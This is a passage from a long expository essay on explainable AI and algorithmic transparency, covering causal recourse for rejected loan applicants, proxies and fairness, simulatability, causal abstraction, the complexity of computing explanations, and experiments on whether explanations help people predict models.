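3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. Her savings become 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000.

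Her total is now $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, which is just enough. The raise in the counterfactual explanation was two and a half times as large as the one she needs.

Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the easiest action whose consequences would reverse the decision. They measure effort by dividing each change by the range of that input, which makes the $10,000 raise about half as hard as saving another $5,000. Someone whose employer never gives raises would disagree, so the causal model does not settle whose effort counts. The model also does not include time, although the extra $3,000 would take a while to accumulate. Beretta argues that the measure of effort should include how long an action's effects take.

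Ignoring the links between inputs can also lead to advice that fails. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, consider a lender that requires income to exceed spending by at least 1. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5, so she appears to need another 0.5 of income. But people who earn more usually spend more. If her spending rises by α for each extra unit she earns, an increase of δ widens the gap by only (1 − α)δ, so she needs

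δ = 0.5 / (1 − α)

If she spends half of any extra income, she needs a raise of 1, twice the amount given in the explanation. If she spends all of it, no raise is large enough.

Karimi and colleagues prove that following the nearest counterfactual is generally sure to produce the inputs it describes only if the changed inputs do not affect any others. They also prove that the action requiring the least effort under a correct causal model never takes more effort than the action based on the nearest counterfactual, if both are feasible.

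They tried their method on German credit data. A model had classified a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months as risky. To follow the nearest counterfactual, he would in effect have had to wait six years. Under their method, he would wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. By their measure, this took 42 percent less effort. For 50 people with unfavourable results, advice from nearest counterfactuals would have taken an average of 39 percent more effort with one type of model and 65 percent more with another. These figures depend on a causal model that the researchers fitted to the data, and nobody followed the advice. The theorem had already ruled out that their method would take more effort, so the experiment could show only how much effort it saved.

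A causal model also shows that people have more control over some inputs than it seems. A person can't change her credit score directly, for example, but she can change her savings, which affect it. A method that excludes every input people can't change directly would miss this indirect control.

### The rejected applicant's next job

Income and years in the job are linked. Barocas and colleagues point out that someone who moves to a better-paid job resets their years in the job to zero, while someone who stays and waits for a raise increases both. Debt is also linked to income, since a person who earns more can repay it faster.

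Suppose that the rejected applicant's current job will give her a raise of 2 each year, and that she could move at once to a job that pays 42. In equations, where *t* is the number of years from now:

- If she stays, income = 30 + 2*t* and years in job = 2 + *t*.
- If she moves, income = 42 and years in job = *t*.
- Debt = 12 − repayments. If she moves and puts a quarter of her extra income of 12 towards the debt, repayments = 3*t*.

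| Plan | Income reaches 40 | Debt under 10 or 5 years in job | Loan approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and wait for raises | After 5 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
| Move and leave the debt at 12 | At once | After 5 years | After 5 years |
| Move and pay down the debt | At once | After 1 year | After 1 year |

She would need five years to reach the counterfactual "an income of 40 and 5 years in the job", not the three suggested by the two years she already has. If she stayed, her income would take that long to reach 40, and if she moved, her years in the job would start again from zero. Repaying debt while she stayed wouldn't help, because her income would still be too low. She could reach "an income of 40 and a debt of 9" in only a year, because moving would raise her income enough to pay down the debt as well.

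The lender could not have worked this out from its algorithm, and a different applicant might reach the opposite conclusion. She should stay if her current job offers a promotion to 40 next year and commuting to the new job would use up all the extra pay.

The lender can also do harm by leaving information out of its letter. Suppose it required all applicants to have spent five years in their current job, but told a long-serving employee only to raise her income and reduce her debt. Barocas and colleagues note that such an applicant might change jobs without knowing that the move would count against her.

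Even the one-year plan assumes that the lender will use the same rule next year, but lenders routinely retrain their models. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues think the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise. An applicant who made the recommended change would then get the loan even if the model had changed in the meantime. This would protect her against changes at the lender, but not against a new employer going bankrupt.

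### How much anyone knows about the causal model

Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that the true causal model is rarely known in practice. They add, reasonably, that the same problem affects anyone who recommends actions, including those who tacitly assume that the inputs don't affect one another. Wachter and colleagues had made that assumption openly. They thought accurate causal models would be difficult to build and explain to the public, and unnecessary for helping people check their records for mistakes, which is one important use of counterfactuals. That defence is sound for typing errors, since correcting a mistyped debt doesn't change anyone's income, but it doesn't work for advice.

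A later paper, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), relaxes the requirement. According to Plečko and colleagues, its approach needs data and a diagram of which variables affect which, but not the exact equations. It either assumes that background terms are added to the effects of the known causes, or gives recommendations less specific to the individual.

Some such compromise is hard to avoid, because data can't always show what would happen to a particular person. Plečko and colleagues illustrate this with two models. To make them concrete, suppose a lender approves anyone with a credit score of at least 1, and that scores average 0 among people who haven't taken a course on managing money and 1 among people who have. An applicant who hasn't taken it scores −0.5. In the first model, the course adds 1 to everybody's score, so she would score 0.5 and still be rejected.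 In the second, it also moves people who were below average to equally far above it, so she would score 1.5 and get the loan.

The distribution of scores in each group is the same in both models. Even a perfect randomised trial could not distinguish the models, because no one both takes the course and skips it. The second model is far-fetched, but we can reject it only by drawing on knowledge of how courses work.

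The person may also change between attempts. Plečko and colleagues describe a student who fails an exam, goes to office hours as advised, and retakes it two weeks later. His ability is probably much the same, but he may be sleeping worse or feeling more stressed. Earlier causal methods treated the second attempt as the first with one thing changed. Plečko and colleagues instead let the hidden conditions partly change, and their method can use records of the same people before and after they act on a recommendation. A lender with many returning applicants could collect such records, which would be better evidence than any model of what people should be able to do.

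### Proxies and indirect effects

Links between inputs also matter to people who suspect discrimination, because an algorithm can use an attribute that it never receives. It does this through proxies, which are inputs that carry information about the missing attribute. *Influence-directed Explanations for Machine Learning* (2018) calls this indirect use. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, therefore rejects the idea that deleting a protected attribute, such as race or sex, is enough to make a model fair.

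Consider a woman with an income of 45, a debt of 12 and 4 years in her job. The lender rejects her. She would have had 6 years in the job if she hadn't spent two years looking after a child, and suppose that she would not have taken this break if she had been a man. The lender doesn't ask about sex. The effect of her sex on the decision has two parts:

- The direct effect is the difference it would make to change her sex on the application and leave everything else alone. It is zero, because the application has no such entry.
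- The indirect effect through years in the job is the difference it would make to give her the years she would have had as a man. It turns the rejection into an approval.

An effect that runs through one particular route like this is called path-specific. Measuring it requires a causal model of people's lives as well as the algorithm. Building that model means knowing how sex affects careers and judging what this woman's career would have been if she had been a man. It isn't obvious that this last question always has an answer. It is much easier to imagine the same woman without the career break than to imagine her as a man with an otherwise similar life.

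Wachter and colleagues cite researchers who nevertheless define fairness in causal terms, including Kilbertus and colleagues and Kusner and colleagues. Kusner's group calls a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different race or sex. The rejection above fails this test, although the lender applied the same rule to everyone. A causal model cannot settle whether the rejection was wrong, because that depends on whether it is acceptable to count time in a job against people who have cared for children.

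Ordinary counterfactual explanations provide only partial evidence about discrimination. In the law school example, the nearest counterfactuals for both black students changed their race to white and raised their exam scores. Wachter and colleagues take this to show that the model's treatment of them depended on race. But they warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. These explanations also would not detect a proxy for race, because the search changes an input without accounting for what influences it.

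A proxy is easier to detect than a causal pathway. Ferrara suggests calculating Shapley scores for each decision, then training a second model to predict people's protected attributes from those scores alone. If the second model does better than chance, he concludes that the original model treats the groups differently. This test requires data on the attribute, but no causal model. It would probably flag the lender's model if women applying there had fewer years in the job on average. It would not show whether the cause was childcare, discrimination by earlier employers, or something else, and these might call for different remedies.

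### Shapley scores that respect causal order

Interventional Shapley scores ignore the links between inputs, and conditional scores treat them only as correlations. *Causal Shapley Values* proposes a calculation in which setting one input to the person's value also changes any inputs that depend on it, as it would in a structural causal model.

The lender in the earlier example looks only at income, and in its city people with high incomes all live in the north and everyone else lives in the south. For each approved applicant, the scores for income and postcode add up to 1/2. How the causal scores divide that total depends on why income and postcode are correlated.

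| Why income and postcode go together | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income determines where people can afford to live | 1/2 | 0 |
| Family wealth determines both | 1/2 | 0 |
| Living in the north gives people access to better-paid jobs | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the first two cases, moving someone to the north would leave her income unchanged, so postcode scores zero. In the third, the move would give her a high income and therefore a loan. The algorithm and the data are the same in every row. To calculate these scores, someone has to know what causes what in the city, and access to the lender's computer would not reveal that.

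This makes the scores more relevant to an applicant deciding whether to move house, but less reliable as a description of the lender. Anyone who took a postcode score of 1/4 as a sign that the lender looks at postcodes would be wrong. A lender that did look at postcodes could also try to explain away a high score with a convenient theory of the local economy.

### Whether transparency requires knowledge of the world

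Vaassen's definition, which refers to the causal explanations of an algorithm's outcomes, would be too demanding if it required knowledge of the labour market. It could be read that way, because an applicant's next job is one of the causes of her next result. Hardly anyone knows what her next job would pay or how much of the money she would spend, so on that reading even a published rule with three thresholds would be rather opaque. It would also be odd to call an algorithm more opaque because its users' careers had become less predictable.

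A better requirement is that she be able to know how the algorithm would respond to different inputs, including several changes at once, and what each input means. The lender can find all of this out. For instance, it knows whether a promotion within the same company resets the count of years in the job. She can then add what she knows about her own life, which is often more than the lender could learn without prying.

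The example explanation card in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) comes close to this. It is for someone whose income a model has predicted to be low, and it recommends a master's degree and working 32 hours a week instead of 25. It adds that working more than 32 hours would not undo the result, that marital status has no influence, and that changing occupation might alter the prediction. The last warning is vague, but it at least alerts her to ask about a new occupation before she changes careers. The card doesn't estimate how a master's degree would affect her working hours.

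This division of labour has exceptions. A lender that recommends a particular action, such as taking a course, is making a claim about the world and should have evidence for it. The woman who took a career break can't be expected to supply a causal model of how sex affects careers, and her lender probably doesn't have a good one. A regulator investigating the lender would need the best model available and data on applicants' sex, which the lender may never have collected. If that evidence doesn't exist, the lender's rule can still be transparent to the woman, but nobody will know how much of her disadvantage it passes on.

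## Simulatability as a test of transparency

If the rejected applicant could run the lender's rule herself, she would not need anyone to choose counterfactuals for her. She could try an income of 42 with a debt of 9, get "approved", and take the better-paid job. This makes simulatability attractive, but researchers disagree about whether it requires that a person can carry out the model's calculation or only that she can predict the result.

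### Stepping through the calculation

Lipton uses the more demanding sense, in which a model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. He admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks that, given the limits of human cognition, its meaning can vary by only a few orders of magnitude. The lender's rule easily meets this standard because it never takes more than three comparisons.

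A model can be too large to read but still quick to apply. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. A tree that is 20 questions deep can have over a million end points, yet a clerk can process any application by answering at most 20 questions. Lipton therefore suggests two types of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the calculation needed for a single prediction. The clerk could work out the result for any applicant but would struggle to describe what sort of applicant the tree rejects.

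A model's type matters less to simulatability than people often assume, because size matters too. A linear model with 10,000 inputs needs 10,000 multiplications for each case, while a neural network with four inputs, three hidden units and one output needs only 15. Lipton rightly concludes that very large linear models, long rule lists and deep trees could all be less transparent than a compact network, although the networks people use for difficult tasks are rarely that small.

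Lipton's next level is decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. A decision tree's test of whether a patient's blood pressure is over 150 qualifies. Lipton warns that the weights of a linear model, which seem to qualify, are fragile because they depend on which other inputs are included. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Vulnerable people are presumably more likely to get vaccinated, so a model that omits these factors can make the vaccine look dangerous. Lipton adds that linear models often need heavily processed inputs to perform as well as neural networks, and such inputs may have little intuitive meaning.

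Lipton's remaining level, algorithmic transparency, is an understanding of the training algorithm. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, treat the levels as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This can't be right on Lipton's definitions, because a person can simulate a rule that the lender's employees wrote by hand, although no training algorithm produced it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues partly avoid this problem by redefining algorithmic transparency as an understanding of how the model gets from input to output.

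The claim that simulatability implies decomposability is harder to defend. Suppose the lender gives a clerk a sheet with the rule "approve if A is at least 40 and either B is under 10 or C is at least 5." She can apply it in seconds without knowing what A, B and C are.

### From running a model to predicting it

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposes two tasks that test whether an explanation helps people. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the model's output and must say how to change the input to get a different one.

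Later researchers changed the counterfactual task. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) shows people a randomly altered input and asks them to predict the output. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) stays closer to the original task by asking the user to change an attribute so that the model's prediction changes. This version has no correct answer for the rejected loan application, because no change to a single attribute would reverse the decision. The 2020 version is easy to set for the same application. For example, users could be asked what the lender would decide if the applicant's income rose to 40.

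None of these tasks requires anyone to carry out the model's calculation. *Evaluating Explainable AI* accordingly calls a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and adds that this ability indicates that the person understands why the model produces its outputs. The second claim is much stronger, and there is reason to doubt it. An experienced clerk who has seen thousands of decisions might do well at forward simulation without knowing any of the model's thresholds.

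The tasks also favour different explanations. In a synthetic study, *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) found that robust explanations, which change little between similar cases, were best for counterfactual simulation. It also found that explanations that mentioned few inputs were best for forward simulation under time pressure.

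High accuracy can also come from knowing nothing but the base rate. If a lender rejects 95 percent of applications, anyone who always guesses "rejected" is right 95 percent of the time. Researchers therefore often measure simulatability gain:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a procedure of this kind for models that answer questions about a text. A predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and an altered question, and predicts how the model will answer the altered one. The predictor then repeats the task with an explanation of the original answer added, so any improvement should be due to the explanation.

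A positive gain can hide a harmful mistake. Suppose the lender's letter to the rejected applicant says only that her income was under 40. To test the letter, we could ask her to predict the decision after four single changes to her application (income to 40, debt to 9, years in the job to 5, and a new postcode) and two double changes (income with debt, and income with years). Without the letter, she might guess "rejected" every time and be right in four of the six cases. With it, she would predict approval whenever income reached 40 and be right in five. The gain is one sixth, or about 17 percentage points. But she would now wrongly expect approval if she raised only her income, which is the change the letter would lead her to make.

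A gain of zero is also hard to interpret. A person who already had the full rule would predict every decision correctly without the letter, so the letter could not improve her score. The measure describes how much an explanation improves a particular predictor's score on particular cases, so an algorithm can be perfectly simulatable even when the gain is zero.

### Systems that outperform people

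Strict simulatability seems to exclude any system that is better than people at its task. A strong game-playing program may examine an enormous number of continuations before each move. If a person could step through this search in reasonable time, she could play as well as the program just by following it. Lipton similarly worries that some arguments against black-box models appear to rule out any model that could match or surpass people at complex tasks. Insisting on models that doctors can follow might win their trust now but prevent better health care later.

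The objection applies only to systems whose advantage comes from doing more calculation than a person can. A training program might instead find a short rule that nobody had thought of. If the lender's three thresholds predicted defaults better than experienced loan officers do, a clerk could still apply them in seconds and outperform officers who didn't know the rule.

For systems that rely on massive calculation, one alternative is to drop the time limit. A person would study the algorithm for a few hours, put her notes away, and then try to run it with a pen and blank paper, however long it took. The game-playing program could pass, because its search method may be short enough to remember. A network with millions of weights or a huge decision tree would fail. This tests whether the algorithm has a description short enough to learn, which seems closer to understanding than the ability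 to follow a manual. But it doesn't help much with individual decisions. Someone who knows how the program searches still can't explain a particular move unless she works through the search, which might take longer than her lifetime.

Another option is to look inside a network for a simpler algorithm that it in effect carries out. People could then simulate that algorithm instead of the full network, and the network's parts would have meanings, as decomposability requires.

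### Finding a simpler algorithm inside a network

Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a match is genuine. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "yes" if the objects are the same within both pairs or different within both. A pair of diamonds and a pair of smiling faces get a "yes", as do a pair of unlike shapes and a pair of unlike faces. If the objects are the same in only one of the pairs, the answer is "no".

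An obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches, and compares the answers. To test whether a network uses it, researchers look for a part of the network's internal state that represents "the first pair matches". They run the network on an input whose first pair doesn't match, then copy that part of its state into a run where both pairs match. If the network uses the algorithm, its answer should switch from "yes" to "no". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps that have the predicted effect.

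A trained network usually spreads each intermediate result over many units, so researchers first need a map from the network's internal values to the algorithm's variables. Most have used linear maps, which in this work roughly rotate the internal values. However, the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when the map is unrestricted.

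They prove that a map then exists from any network to any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer of the network loses information about the input.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

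Since every layer still contains all the information about the input, a sufficiently complicated map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. Similarly, a codebook with an entry for every possible state of a machine could make the machine appear to follow almost any procedure that gives the same answers.

Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. The researchers asked language models to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". With non-linear maps, even models with random weights matched a simple algorithm for this task perfectly. These models had learned nothing, so most of the match must have come from the maps.

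Such a match can still have value, because a proof that a map exists does not guarantee that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names absent from its training data, its accuracy was low. They also found no good map for one of the three algorithms they tried on the matching task, probably because their mapping method was not powerful enough.

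Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but distinguish implementation from explanation. They are willing to say a network implements an algorithm even under a very contrived map, because the map still gives correct answers to every what-if question the algorithm implies. For one precisely specified behaviour of one system, they find it hard to see what more anyone could demand. But people usually want to know what a system will do in cases they have not observed. If a child really uses the matching algorithm, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. On this view, good explanations are compact and predict such new cases.

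That standard is reasonable but not easy to apply. Restricting researchers to linear maps prevents the most extreme results, but *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also produce spurious features. In one test, a map revealed a pathway by which the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Simple rotations, however, missed meaningful structure in tasks that needed a more flexible map.

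This dispute matters less to loan applicants than to engineers. The theorem concerns networks and algorithms that give the same outputs, so the competing accounts of a lender's network would predict the same output for every application but differ over how the network produces it. Vaassen's definition does not require an applicant to know the mechanism, so she could know how the network responds to her income without knowing whether any part of it represents "can afford repayments".

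### How hard it is to answer why-questions

Explaining a model's decisions may take a great deal of calculation, even when everyone can see how the model works. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a journal that uses a model to accept or reject papers. An author might want to know the smallest revision that would get her paper accepted, which of the paper's features were enough to get it rejected whatever else it contained, or how often papers with certain features are accepted.

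They worked out how hard such questions are for three types of model with yes-or-no inputs. "Fast" in the table means some method always finishes in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the model's size.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these facts guarantee the decision? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
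| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Fast | Harder still |
| How many cases with these facts would the model accept? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For entries not marked "Fast", no known method is fast in every case. Running one of these models on a single input is still quick, even for a network. A computer, or a person working patiently through a deep tree, can therefore produce a decision easily but be unable to find its shortest explanation.

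The lender's rule is small enough that a person can answer all four questions by hand. Reversing the rejection takes two changes, and an income under 40 guarantees rejection. If income is at least 40, the lender accepts three of the four combinations of the other two conditions.

Networks do worst overall, which fits the common view that they are the least interpretable of the three. Neither trees nor linear models do better than the other overall. Barceló and colleagues also found that, under a further assumption about complexity, the smallest-change question is harder for a certain kind of network with 36 layers than for one with 6.

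Other results complicate the common advice to use models that people can read. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) studied only models with fully visible rules and found that some explanations still required an impractical amount of computation. Certain explanations are harder to find for sets of simple if-then rules than for trees, even though the rules look easy to understand. Combining several models can make explanations harder to compute. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) reports that most of the questions it studied stay manageable for a fixed number of combined trees, but finding the smallest sufficient set of facts does not. Combined linear models are harder to explain than combined trees.

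An explanation is often much easier to compute if it doesn't have to be the shortest possible. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees a tree's decision is NP-hard, but a computer can quickly find a set that guarantees the decision and contains no unnecessary facts. For the rejected applicant, debt and years in the job form such a set. It is larger than the set that contains only her income, but she may well find it just as informative.

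All these results describe the worst case, and many real models will be easier to explain. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions refer to what people find understandable.

### Whether simulation provides a causal explanation

Running a model on altered inputs is an intervention in Woodward's sense, so a person who can simulate an algorithm in full can answer every what-if question about its inputs. This suggests that a simulatable algorithm is also causally transparent, though this may not always be true.

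The steps of a single calculation may reveal very little, though. Suppose two lenders program the original three-threshold rule as decision trees. One tree checks income first and rejects the applicant because her income of 30 is under 40. The other checks debt first, then years in the job, and rejects her without checking her income. Both lenders make the same decision on every possible application, so the decisions depend on the inputs in the same way. But a clerk who worked through the first tree would mention only income, and one who worked through the second would mention only debt and years. Each would have found facts that guarantee the rejection, but neither would know what it takes to reverse it.

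The clerks could find out by running more cases. If an algorithm has 20 yes-or-no inputs and each run takes a minute, testing every change of one or two inputs to a given application takes 210 runs, or three and a half hours. Testing all 1,048,576 possible applications would take one clerk about two years without a break, and the clerk might still not see a pattern in the decisions.

Vaassen's definition requires that a person be in a position to *grasp* how the outcome varies with its causes. The clerk has access to all the necessary facts, so on a generous reading she meets this requirement, but it seems a stretch to call an algorithm transparent to someone because she could understand it after two years of arithmetic. Simulation provides a causal explanation with reasonable effort for a small rule, or for a few questions about one application, but it may not do so for the general behaviour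 of a large model.

Simulation also needs meaningful inputs to help anyone plan. A clerk with the sheet about A, B and C can discover that raising A to 40 and cutting B to 9 reverses the rejection, but she can't tell the applicant what to do because she doesn't know what A and B stand for. Planning requires decomposability only in the inputs, since an applicant doesn't need to know what the intermediate calculations mean. No one can detect a mistyped debt by simulation, or by any other experiment on the model alone.

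### Whether causal knowledge allows prediction

An applicant can know the main causes of a lender's decisions and still be unable to simulate those decisions. Suppose she knows that more income, less debt and more years in the job all help, and that too low an income rules out a loan. She can't say what would happen to someone with an income of 38, a debt of 5 and 6 years in the job, because she doesn't know that the minimum income is 40. Similarly, in Vaassen's example of the volume switch, people can know that the switch controls the volume, but few could predict the number of decibels.

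The more someone learns about how a model's decision depends on its inputs, the better they can predict its outputs. If they knew the effect of every combination of inputs and could do the calculation, they could predict every output. Hardly anyone knows that much about a large model, and trying to learn it would often be a waste of effort. Someone who ignores hundreds of weak inputs may mispredict a few close cases and still know what to work on.

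People can also predict decisions correctly while being wrong about their causes. Suppose that everyone in the north of a city has a high income and no one elsewhere does. A lender that looks only at income would approve every applicant from the north and no one else. A person who believed that the lender judged applicants by their postcode would still predict every real decision correctly in a test of forward simulation.

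Counterfactual simulation can expose her mistake if the altered cases separate the two inputs. If we changed only the postcode on a southern application, she would wrongly predict an approval, but she would pass again if we changed income and postcode together, as they vary in the city's data. The claim in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that successful prediction indicates an understanding of why the model gives its output is therefore too strong in general. It is more plausible when the test includes unusual combinations of inputs and the predictor cannot use a copy of the model or ignore the explanation.

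Vaassen claims that his account captures simulatability. These cases refute that claim if it means that anything a person can simulate is also causally transparent to her. The claim is partly right if it means only that we can define simulatability in causal terms, because the ability to predict an algorithm's output for any inputs is the ability to say what would happen under any intervention on them. But Lipton also requires a person to do the calculation in reasonable time, which depends on her skill at arithmetic as well as on the model. If the clerk learned to multiply twice as fast, the algorithm would become more simulatable to her, although she would have learned nothing about what causes its decisions.

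## Experiments on whether explanations help people predict an algorithm

A lender is more likely to give a rejected loan applicant an explanation than its full decision rule. Researchers can test whether such explanations help people predict an algorithm's decisions. In a typical experiment, participants see how an algorithm decided some cases, with or without explanations, and then predict its decisions in others.

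### Seeing a model's weights

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues recruited 3,800 people for four experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and only some participants saw its weights. The two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same price for almost every apartment, so the groups differed only in how they saw the model.

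In the first experiment, participants guessed the model's price before seeing it. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed best. People who saw the weights of the eight-feature model guessed worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. With its weights visible, the eight-feature model is easily simulatable by Lipton's stricter standard, since it takes only eight multiplications and some addition, but presumably few participants did the arithmetic. A model that someone could work through in a few minutes can therefore be harder to predict in practice than one whose weights are hidden.

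Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overpriced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment that the researchers made up. The two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000. Participants who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices divided by ten, had the same result.

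The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they heard about the model, and showing the weights did no harm. In the fourth, showing the weights did harm again, except when a message warned participants that the apartment was unusual. These results fit that explanation, but the evidence about large mistakes comes from only three apartments, two of them invented.

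### Explanation methods for complex models

Many models are too complicated for a list of weights to be much use, so people use methods such as LIME to summarize how they work. *Evaluating Explainable AI* tested five explanation methods on 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted whether one model would classify film reviews as positive, or whether another would classify people in census data as earning over $50,000. The models misclassified half of the cases, so the students couldn't predict their outputs well just by working out the correct classifications.

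Without explanations, students correctly predicted about 63 percent of the decisions on reviews and 71 percent of those on census data. LIME raised their accuracy on the census data by 11 percentage points. A method that compares each case with a typical example raised it by nearly 10 points when students had to predict the effect of altering a case. No other improvement was statistically significant, even when students saw a combination of methods. The paper makes 20 such comparisons, grouping the same answers in two ways. At the usual 5 percent threshold, one in 20 would look significant on average even if explanations never helped, so two significant results are weak evidence. But the margins of error were around 10 points, so the study could have missed real benefits.

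In one failure, a method explained a positive rating by the word "bittersweet", which was enough to make that rating very likely. Students then had to predict the rating of an altered review in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet". The explanation applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help. After seeing explanations from the various methods, students got this case right in only 7 of 13 attempts. Similarly, a letter that mentions only the applicant's low income doesn't help the applicant predict the decision at a higher income.

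In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test with 1,150 people, using models that classify images. They compared six methods that produce heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the model. Participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heat maps. They repeated this twice with other images.

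The results depended heavily on the task:

- A model that was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves relied on the background, such as snow. By the last round, people who had seen no heat maps predicted 63 percent of its answers, and people who had seen maps from the best method predicted 84 percent.
- For a model that sorted leaves into two plant families, three of the six methods helped. The best raised accuracy from 79 to 86 percent in the last round.
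- For a model that often confused red foxes with kit foxes, none of the methods helped.

Colin and colleagues think the reason is that a heat map shows which part of an image matters but not what about it matters. People can guess this when the map highlights snow, but when it highlights a fox's ear, they still don't know whether the model responds to the ear's shape, size or colour. This is plausible, but three tasks are not much evidence for a general explanation.

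They also measured faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what drove the output, by removing the highlighted pixels and checking how far the model's score fell. Methods that scored well on faithfulness were not more useful to people, and some of the least useful were among the most faithful. Engineers who choose a method by its faithfulness score alone may therefore choose one that helps people very little.

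### "Because" and "if"

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) compared different explanations of the same decision in *Features of Explainability*. They showed 127 people the decisions of an invented app that judges whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. The app considers how much the person drank, over how long, their weight, their gender and whether they had eaten. One group was told only the decision, for example that John was over the limit. Another read a causal explanation, that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A third read a counterfactual explanation, that he would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units. Participants judged 40 cases with this feedback and another 40 without it. The table shows their accuracy over all 80 cases and their ratings on two questionnaires.

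| Explanation | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |

People made significantly better predictions with counterfactual explanations than with no explanation, but not significantly better than with causal explanations. They still found counterfactual explanations much more satisfying and trustworthy than causal ones.

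"Causal explanation" means much less in this experiment than it does for Vaassen. The sentence about the 4 units includes a cause but not how the outcome varies with it. The counterfactual adds some of that information by placing John's limit between 3 and 4 units. In Vaassen's terms, the experiment compared less causal information with more, and accuracy differed by only about 2 points.

In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) made the causal and counterfactual explanations more alike by leaving out the numbers. For example, participants read either that Zoe was under the limit because she drank few units, or that she would have been over it if she had drunk more. For half of the 177 participants, the researchers relabelled the cases as unfamiliar chemicals that were safe or unsafe to handle. People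 again rated the counterfactuals as more helpful but did not predict the app's decisions any better with them. They correctly predicted 66 percent of the decisions about alcohol and 56 percent of those about chemicals.

Counterfactuals did have an advantage in a second experiment, in which 173 people imagined that each case described their own situation and decided whether to drive or handle the chemical. Those who had seen counterfactuals agreed with the app more often, but they did clearly better in only 8 of the 16 cases, while people who had seen causal explanations did clearly better in 6. Counterfactuals helped when the app's answer was "safe" and causal explanations helped when it was "unsafe", so the more useful explanation was always the one that mentioned the danger.

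In two further experiments, Celar and Byrne reversed every decision and explanation, so that drinking on an empty stomach seemed to keep people under the limit. Participants correctly predicted the app's decisions about alcohol only 42 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing, and its decisions about chemicals 52 percent of the time. They seem to have relied on what they already knew about alcohol instead of what they had seen the app do.

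A rough calculation suggests that participants learned little from the app. Suppose that experience with the app raises accuracy by the same number of percentage points whether the app is normal or reversed. If participants' prior beliefs about alcohol agree with the normal app 62 percent of the time, they agree with the reversed one 38 percent of the time. Adding 4 points to each gives the observed 66 and 42 percent. The same calculation for chemicals, with 52 and 48 percent, also gives 4 points. Most of the participants' success with alcohol therefore probably came from what they already knew. The experiments did not include a group that saw no explanations, so it is unknown how much of the 4 points came from the explanations.

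### Ranges for loan applicants

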